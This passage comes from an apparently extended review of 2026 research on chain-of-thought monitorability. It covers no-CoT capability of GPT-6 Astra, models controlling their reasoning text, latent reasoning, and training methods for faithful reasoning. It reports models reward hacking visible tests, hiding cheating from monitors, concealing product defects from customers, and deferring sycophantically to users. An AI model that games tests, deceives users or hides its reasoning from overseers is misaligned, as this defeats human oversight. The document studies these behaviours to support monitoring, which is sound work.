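where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. A horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that the model computes for 30 minutes. It means that the model solves about half of the problems that take people that long.

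The UK AI Security Institute measured this horizon on competition mathematics for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a result of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an independent test on 37 benchmarks, only some of them mathematical. The researchers told Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. They estimated a time horizon of 2.5 hours for short answers, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 on almost the same short-answer benchmarks. Astra's horizon was harder to measure because it scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and it failed so few of the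 longer tasks that the fitted curve was nearly flat.

That figure isn't credible, since the same curve would have Astra solving about 27% of problems that take people 96 hours. The authors therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Other assumptions about these added benchmarks gave typical values between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours, and leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes. The authors think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They had expected, based on data up to April 2026, that horizons would reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

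A single horizon also hides a lot of variation. Even with the imaginary benchmarks, the curve falls slowly, from 80% success on tasks of 1.5 minutes to 20% on tasks of nearly 4 hours. The accuracies on individual benchmarks need no such assumptions:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of links (n-hop lookup) | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
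| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Only Astra received a special prompt, which may account for part of the difference. But a gain from 1% to 55% is probably too large for the prompt alone to explain. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error, so it had not reached the limit that Ran-Milo and colleagues proved for such tasks.

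Filler tokens also helped. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 12 percentage points.

### Better prediction and unwritten steps

Much of the growth in no-CoT capability seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success at this stage by perplexity. If a base model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, its perplexity is

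$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied two indirect measures of monitorability. The first, no-CoT capability, is how well a model performs without a chain of thought. It improved with lower perplexity and some architectural changes. The second, CoT controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

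draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly correlates with the no-CoT capability of the models that developers later train from it. The post asks all leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

A correlation across models can't establish the cause, because newer models usually have more parameters and more data as well as lower perplexity. One plausible cause is that people often leave out steps when they write. If a web page says "36 + 59 = 95" without any working, a model can predict "95" reliably only by doing the addition before that token. Raising the probability of "95" from 50% to 90% lowers the loss on that token from 0.69 to 0.11, so pretraining favors networks that do the unwritten steps in their activations. If this is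 right, no-CoT capability is hard to avoid, because the objective that makes a base model better also trains it to do steps without writing them.

### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

On OpenAI's monitorability tests, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, including a larger number that were empty or nearly empty. Among longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests.

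In other tests, a gap remained even at these lengths. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. This resembles the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues found in a much smaller model, so it isn't new with Astra.

However, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Averaged over all tests, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but one that saw everything generally did worse. A model with a short or empty chain of thought can therefore give more open final answers, though here they didn't make up for the information missing from the chain of thought.

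The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models. People could generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. In adversarial tests, Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write out.

### Instructions about the chain of thought

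A model that can control its chain of thought could write text that is mostly unrelated to how it reaches its answer. To measure this ability, OpenAI created CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain keywords.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models obeyed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. The models often continued to violate it after writing that they were doing so. Larger models did somewhat better. Controllability fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter open model trained on mathematics, it fell more than tenfold during training.

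Six months later, the picture had changed. Longer chains of thought give a model more chances to break the rule, so OpenAI compared traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the March finding. OpenAI was still investigating why, but was fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought was not the cause. It also found that controllability correlated with no-CoT capability.

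That correlation suggests a way to reconcile the two results. Following an instruction about its text may interfere with a model's problem-solving only when the model needs that text to solve the problem. Reinforcement learning may have made a small model depend more on its written steps, while Astra could already answer many of the test questions without them. But the March result on training comes from a single small model, and the length of its traces may also have changed during training.

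Two of OpenAI's examples show why the kind of control matters. In one, Astra had to alternate upper and lower case while solving a physics problem about decaying particles. It did so, but the trace still contained the formula and each intermediate value up to the result of 54.13, so a reader could check the calculation. In the other, Astra had to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer.

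The second trace doesn't help explain the answer, but the answer is a fact that a model can recall without any steps. It would be more worrying if Astra could have replaced its calculation in the physics trace with text about the desk and the mug. Researchers could test this by measuring controllability only on problems that a model gets wrong when it must answer immediately.

### Recurrent depth and continuous latent reasoning

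Developers can also change the network so that it does more steps in sequence before it writes a token. In a network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the activations pass through the same block of layers several times:

$$z_{r+1}=f(z_r),\qquad r=1,\dots,R$$

Here $f$ is the block, $z_r$ is the activations before round $r$, and $R$ is the number of rounds. Suppose a network has 10 layers, then a block of 20 layers that it runs three times, then 10 more layers. It has the weights of a 40-layer network but runs 80 layers in sequence. It still outputs an ordinary token at the end, so with a small fixed number of rounds it resembles a network with more layers.

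Continuous latent reasoning goes further and removes the written tokens. In a method called Coconut, the network doesn't turn its final activations $h_t$ at position $t$ into a token, but takes them directly as its next input:

$$x_{t+1}=h_t$$

A related method, CODI, first passes $h_t$ through a small trained network. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas $h_t$ contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each latent step increases opaque serial depth.

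Reasoning in latent steps changes which explanation methods work. Because nothing is sampled between these steps, resampling produces no alternative continuations to compare until the model starts writing again. Researchers also have no sentences to remove or paraphrase. But gradients can pass through the whole sequence of latent steps, so researchers regain some of the tools that sampled tokens had blocked. They are again explaining activations, which is harder here because the computation spans many forward passes.

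### Architecture or general capability

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. ("Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in activations that people can't read.) The worry was mainly about later models with many more rounds. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

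Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, agrees that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is diminishing, but gives three other reasons:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they want to leave unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
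- Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

If these reasons are the main ones, other companies should expect the same decline even if they don't change their architecture. But if recurrent depth is the main cause, a company could avoid much of the decline by not using it.

In its system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability. It gives no such assurance about no-CoT capability, and its November study found that some architectural changes improve that capability. draganover also treats architecture as a cause, in addition to perplexity.

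Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which rules out a very large number of rounds, at least for a single token. But the fall in monitorability is relative to Sol, and two models within that range can differ in depth by up to a factor of four. Nobody has shown how greater depth translates into minutes of human work, so we can't tell from his statement how much of the roughly ninefold rise in the horizon came from the architecture.

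The pattern of results doesn't settle the question either. Astra improved greatly on tasks that need many sequential steps, such as following links. A deeper network would explain this, but better training could also teach a network to make fuller use of the layers it already has. Even Gemma 3 27B's opaque serial depth is far greater than the number of steps a person would need to follow ten links. The large gain in graduate-level science may also come partly from better recall, which needs little extra depth.

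A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, one with the repeated rounds and one without, and compare their no-CoT capability at the same perplexity. Outsiders can't run that test on Astra. Sheffield and colleagues have proposed that companies publish how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, which would at least give outsiders a number to use instead of leaked details. The evidence so far supports general capability as a major cause of the decline, but leaves open how much recurrent depth contributed.

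### How often latent steps can be read

If future models do reason in activations, their reasoning might still be explainable. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to recover readable steps from Coconut and CODI. They trained versions of two small language models, with 124 million and about 1 billion parameters, to use six latent steps per problem.

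The researchers first checked whether the models needed the latent steps by ending the latent reasoning early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Earlier work had argued that Coconut solves such puzzles by exploring many paths in parallel in its latent steps, but this can't explain its performance if it does equally well without them. On school arithmetic, the answers did depend on the latent steps, so the researchers studied those problems further.

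In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords that take 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus that take 5 minutes each, and the model must find her total time. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers translated each latent step into its ten highest-scoring tokens, much as the logit lens does. In one of the Coconut models, the highest-scoring token was 30 at one position, 40 at a later one and 70 later still.

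To do this at scale, a program worked backwards from the answer and checked whether the numbers needed for each step appeared earlier or in the question. It found a complete valid solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of those they answered incorrectly. As a control, the researchers looked for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

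The upper figure depends on one model, the smaller Coconut model. Its latent steps contained both the results and the numbers that went into them, and the program found a solution without using the question in 65% of correct cases. For the other three models, it did so in only 8% to 17% of correct cases. Their latent steps mostly held intermediate results, and the program had to supply the rest.

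This search requires knowing the solution in advance, and someone auditing a wrong answer usually doesn't know it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, which takes the highest-scoring number at each latent step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then tests each calculation by changing the question. If 30 came from 10 × 3, changing the 10 minutes to 12 should change the 30 to 36.

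They ran each test three times with different changes. In the smaller Coconut model, they could confirm a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to succeed at least once, and for 67% if it had to succeed all three times. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so failing to find a readable solution could be a warning that the answer is wrong. The rates for the larger Coconut model were up to 49 points lower than for the smaller one. With CODI, model size made little difference.

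A confirmed step shows that a number in the activations changes with the question as the calculation predicts. It doesn't show that the final answer depends on that number, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They could test this by changing the 30 inside the network and checking whether the answer changes too.

Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that latent steps help much. Using the same data, they trained models that could answer immediately, with latent steps or with written steps. Even on arithmetic, latent steps gained at most about 6 percentage points over an immediate answer, while written steps beat latent ones by 3.5 to 29 points. So a model may use its latent steps because training put the calculation there, even where it could have learned to answer without them.

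The methods are also unlikely to work unchanged on a large model. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which encourages their latent steps to resemble written ones, and school arithmetic problems have only a few steps, with numbers as results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that translating activations into tokens may fail for models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, because their steps are less closely tied to ordinary language.

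## Training models to write more faithful reasoning

As models come to need their written steps less, developers who want those steps to be informative may have to train for it. Levy and colleagues see a basic difficulty with this, because the same tokens that already have to carry the computation from one forward pass to the next would also have to describe it faithfully.

The text a model needs to continue its reasoning can leave out information a reader needs to understand it. Suppose a professor's opinion makes a model favour option B. The model has to keep favouring B as it continues, but it doesn't need a record of why. A private code might also carry intermediate results in fewer tokens than plain English. In a long calculation, the same text serves both purposes. The model writes 96 because it needs the number later, and a reader learns the intermediate result from the same token.

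A model could often meet both demands by writing a little more, such as one extra sentence about the professor. Making that sentence true is harder because the developer needs a way to check it during training. Existing methods check different things, and can make the answer depend more on the text, make the text disclose more of what influenced the answer, or bring the text closer to the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

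### Why rewarding good-looking text can backfire

If a developer penalises reasoning that looks like cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without showing it in its reasoning. If cheating still earns the task reward, the model gets more reward by hiding it than by stopping. Training then favours reasoning that looks the same whether or not the model cheats, so the reasoning is no longer evidence of whether it did.

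OpenAI argues that ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this because it never penalises the contents of the chain of thought. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding only the output can still cause the problem. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

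*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability sometimes rises early in reinforcement learning, even without an objective that targets it. The effect depended strongly on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it included instruction-following examples.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Instead of rewarding text for how it looks, a developer can reward it for making the model's own output predictable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, based such a reward on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. GRPO already samples several attempts per question. For attempt $i$, with prompt $x$, chain of thought $z_i$ and an output $o_i$ of $|o_i|$ tokens, the reward is

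$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

The reward compares the output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all $n$ chains for the same question. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.275)\approx 1.07$. If all four chains made the answer equally probable, the reward would be zero.

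The calculation needs no monitor, so the model gets no signal about how to pass a particular monitor's checks. But the reward gives the model little incentive to disclose a hint. All the attempts share one prompt, so if the hint is a professor's opinion and it moves every attempt to answer B, the reward is about zero whether or not the text mentions the professor.

The text can also predict the wrong things about the output. Suppose a monitor wants to know whether a program cheats. Anwar and colleagues show that the mutual information between the text and the program is the sum of what the text reveals about cheating and what else it reveals about the program. Training could raise only the second part, for example with text that reveals the program's variable names but not whether it cheats. Text written in a private code would also raise the total.

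The researchers tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, the model could earn full reward by passing two visible tests, while a third was hidden. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. With only the task reward, the monitor became less accurate on two of the three tasks, and rewarding the monitor's approval made the monitor less accurate on all three. Adding the mutual-information reward largely preserved the monitor's accuracy. It also eliminated cheating in coding, prevented it in mathematics and reduced it in the third task, which was translating theorems into formal code. The researchers designed the coding and mathematics tasks to encourage cheating, so the results don't show how often these problems arise in ordinary training.

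In the mathematics task, the model trained for the monitor's approval learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked genuine, but the model trained with the mutual-information reward added did not. Ratings of the text alone would have shown only part of this difference, since a language model judge gave their reasoning similar average scores for completeness, 3.27 and 3.33 out of 4 respectively.

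### Repairing text that hides cheating

In a follow-up study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) moved the reward to a separate training stage with no task reward. They capped it so that the most informative quarter of attempts all receive the same amount, which concentrates training on the least informative ones. They also penalised changes in what the model outputs after a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving its words new, private meanings.

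They applied this to a Qwen model that had learned to pass the visible coding tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor:

| Training | Mean CoT length (tokens) | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information with the penalty | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
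| Mutual information without the penalty | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length only | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Extra length explains little of the improvement in detection, since the model rewarded for length wrote about as much. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Also, the share of programs that passed the visible tests, whether or not they were correct, fell from 97.5% to 75.2%.

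The starting model could already write correct code when its input included suitable reasoning, and much of the effect of training was to make it write such reasoning more often. This is useful for safety, but it doesn't explain what the starting model was doing when it cheated.

The method also worked on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Anwar and colleagues had trained, following another team's recipe, to conceal product defects from customers. The model explicitly denied the defect in 24.5% of the conversations that involved one, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of these denials, up from 39.5%. The reasoning did not get longer.

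In both experiments, the output depended more on the text and agreed better with it after training. On questions that tested whether a smaller model would comply with harmful requests, agreement improved but causal dependence did not. The researchers also used Du and colleagues' method to measure the share of traces in which some stretch of text changed the probability of the final answer. For the original gpt-oss-120b on science questions, that share rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, with widely overlapping error ranges. The evidence is therefore stronger for better agreement than for greater causal dependence, and it doesn't show that the text discloses more hints.

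### Making information flow through the chain of thought

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how training updates the weights. They want information to pass from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, and set three conditions:

- The text is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that $H(A\mid C)$ is low.
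- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing once the text is known, so that $I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$.
- It is necessary if changing the text changes the answer.

A model's written reasoning is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the model's reliance on such unmentioned hints because it rewards only the answer.

Their most successful method, CoT Gradient, allows only the computation at chain-of-thought positions to change the weights directly. For a layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and offset $b$, they write

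$$Y=(X\odot m)\,W+\big(X\odot(1-m)\big)\,\text{sg}(W)+b$$

Here $m$ is 1 at chain-of-thought positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\text{sg}(W)$ is a copy of the weights that the update treats as fixed. This leaves the layer's output unchanged but prevents training from directly reinforcing computation at the answer positions, where the model might copy a hint. Two other methods block the connection from answer to prompt during the update, and a fourth disturbs the prompt's activations so that the model can rely on them less.

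The researchers first trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess but seldom wrote it in its reasoning. All four methods made the guess appear more often. However, the frequency of the guess is a weak measure of disclosure, because a trace that calculates the right answer without relying on the guess will also contain the professor's number whenever the professor is right.

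In a more convincing, causal test, the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. Ordinary training made the prompt increasingly more influential than the reasoning. With CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, the reasoning influenced the answer about as much as the prompt did, or more.

In a second task, Gemma models repaired faulty code and could earn full reward by storing the answers to the visible tests in a table. They learned to cheat this way under every method. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never contained the table. Three of the four methods made the table appear there much more often, so an auditor could see the cheating.

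The best evidence on disclosure comes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics without hints. When researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. It explicitly acknowledged the hints less often as ordinary training progressed, but its rate of acknowledgement stayed stable with CoT Gradient. This suggests that the effect can carry over to hints the model never saw in training.

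The paper's theory treats the chain of thought as a single channel, but both the words and the activations at their positions can carry information. Even when attention from the answer to the prompt is blocked, the answer positions can still read activations from the chain of thought, which can contain information from the prompt. A hint could therefore influence the answer through these cached activations without appearing in the words, as intermediate results did in the experiments with rows of dots. *CASE* (2026) blocks the same direct path whenever the model generates an answer, so it also leaves this indirect path open.

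*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that, in the models it examined, high monitorability went with more attention from the answer to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. More attention to the prompt is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. An observer may be able to predict an answer well from reasoning that the answer barely depends on.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

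To train for disclosure directly, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, test whether the reasoning helps another model predict what would happen without a hint:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and writes its reasoning.
2. It answers the same question without the hint.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the second question.
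4. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the prediction right.
5. Training makes reasoning that allows correct predictions more probable and misleading reasoning less probable.

Written out, with reasoning and answer $r^+,y^+$ for a good example and $r^-,y^-$ for a misleading one, training minimises

$$-R\,\ln p(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;0.4\,R\,\ln\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\big)$$

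$R$ weights examples by how much the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. Reporting every hint as an influence on the answer would be a poor strategy, because the simulator would then predict changes that didn't happen.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and argued that the act was minor. After training, it first argued that the answer should be yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see that it did.

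Hase and Potts trained models on up to 1,000 two-choice questions per dataset. On a dataset of logical inferences, the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to new kinds of hint and to other datasets. Training helped much more than asking a model for faithful reasoning or telling it how the test worked.

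This is the strongest evidence that training can increase disclosure, but the improvement depended on the type of hint. The combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. For more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers, not from the reasoning. Training on hints didn't carry over to these general changes.

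The test also doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the new text. The model might choose "no" from the prompt alone, then write a sentence that accurately discloses the influence of the user's opinion but has no effect on the answer.

### Self-consistency as a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a broader objective of which counterfactual simulation can be seen as one form. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They would add a function $\phi$ that scores the relationship between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$:

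$$\max_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective and $\lambda$ is the weight on consistency. For chains of thought, one changes a factor in the prompt that is described as decisive in the text. If the text is consistent with how the answer responds, $\phi$ is 0, and otherwise it is −1. For example, if a model rejects a candidate as overqualified, the second prompt could remove the candidate's advanced degree. If the model still rejects the candidate, the stated reason was probably not decisive.

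This version can catch false reasons but not omitted ones. If a model never mentions a candidate's name, this version would never test it on a second prompt with a different name. Hase and Potts avoid this problem for hints by choosing what to change themselves, but they have to suspect an influence before they can test for it.

Pres and colleagues also describe using consistency to remove an influence instead of disclosing it, by training a model to give the same answer whatever the user prefers. They warn that a model could satisfy a consistency test with overly cautious answers, so they keep the ordinary objective. They cite a study in which consistency training made some models more sycophantic. Their paper is a proposal with no new training results, so it can't show which kind of faithfulness would improve.

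### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings another

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called FaithMATE to test how improving a model on one measure of faithfulness affects the others. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored each on one measure, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain. They then scored the trained model on all the measures.

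Contextual measures change the text or the input. Four of the study's measures cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, replace it with filler, or paraphrase it. Paraphrasing should leave the answer unchanged, while the other three changes should make the original answer less probable. A fifth measure compares the words of the question that matter for the reasoning with those that matter for the answer.

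Parametric faithfulness instead concerns the model's weights. For each step of the reasoning, researchers train the model to forget the knowledge behind it, such as the fact that rest is good for health. The score is the share of steps for which forgetting changes the answer:

$$\text{ff}_{\text{cont}}=\frac{\text{number of steps whose removal from the weights changes the answer}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

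This tests whether the model relies on the knowledge it cites in its text. It doesn't reveal knowledge the model uses but never writes down, and it works poorly for mathematics, where forgetting a number could disrupt many other calculations.

The study used three ordinary models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Training on a contextual measure improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases, and training on parametric faithfulness improved contextual measures in 47 of 55. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target, but the two success rates are almost equal (83% and 85%), and the second leaves out one training run. The size of the gains is better evidence for their conclusion. Training on contextual measures achieved about 21% to 83% of the parametric gain from training on parametric faithfulness directly,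 depending on the measure and dataset.

Contextual measures transferred less well to one another. Training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases (67%). Training models to respond to inserted mistakes made them less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its text may also react to harmless rewording.

Most gains were small. On measures that mostly run from −1 to 1, the average improvement was 0.013 when models were trained to imitate the best chains and 0.020 when training also used the worst chains as negative examples. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how a judge recognises disclosure. Their results therefore don't show whether greater dependence on the text leads to more disclosure, which is the effect an auditor would most want.

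### Costs and scale

Training for faithfulness usually changed accuracy little. Counterfactual simulation training lowered it by 1 to 2 percentage points, and Hase and Potts expect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent this drop. CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training on mathematics. FaithMATE raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points on one dataset and left it almost unchanged on the other. *CRoS*, which adds a reward for answers that depend causally on the reasoning, also reports better accuracy.

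The effect on length varies more. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning alone, the average chain of thought grew from 137 to 187 words. With rewritten examples, it stayed at 133 words, and training was more than five times faster. So more faithful text doesn't have to be longer, at least when one sentence about a hint is enough.

Training a model to write less makes the tension between state and description easier to see. When Anwar and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b, a judge's combined rating for completeness and legibility on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Mutual-information training then recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. A simple reward for length was competitive, so some of the missing information may just have needed more tokens. But length can also come from detours. Liu and colleagues point out that a trace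 can be faithful but inefficient if the model really follows a line of reasoning that contributes nothing to the answer.

The largest models in these experiments were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, both well behind the leading models of late 2026. CoT Gradient and related methods were tested on models of up to 12 billion parameters. No published result shows any of these methods working on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, and there is reason to doubt that they would work unchanged. If a model reaches the same answer whatever it writes, every chain of thought predicts that answer equally well, so the mutual-information reward can't favor one over another.

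In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose training models to end some forward passes early, which would leave less room for unwritten computation. Their post is a proposal written to find collaborators.

A model trained to write informative text might also stop doing so under pressure. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when told to. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in this ability after their own training. They have not yet established whether the gains from that training would survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor.
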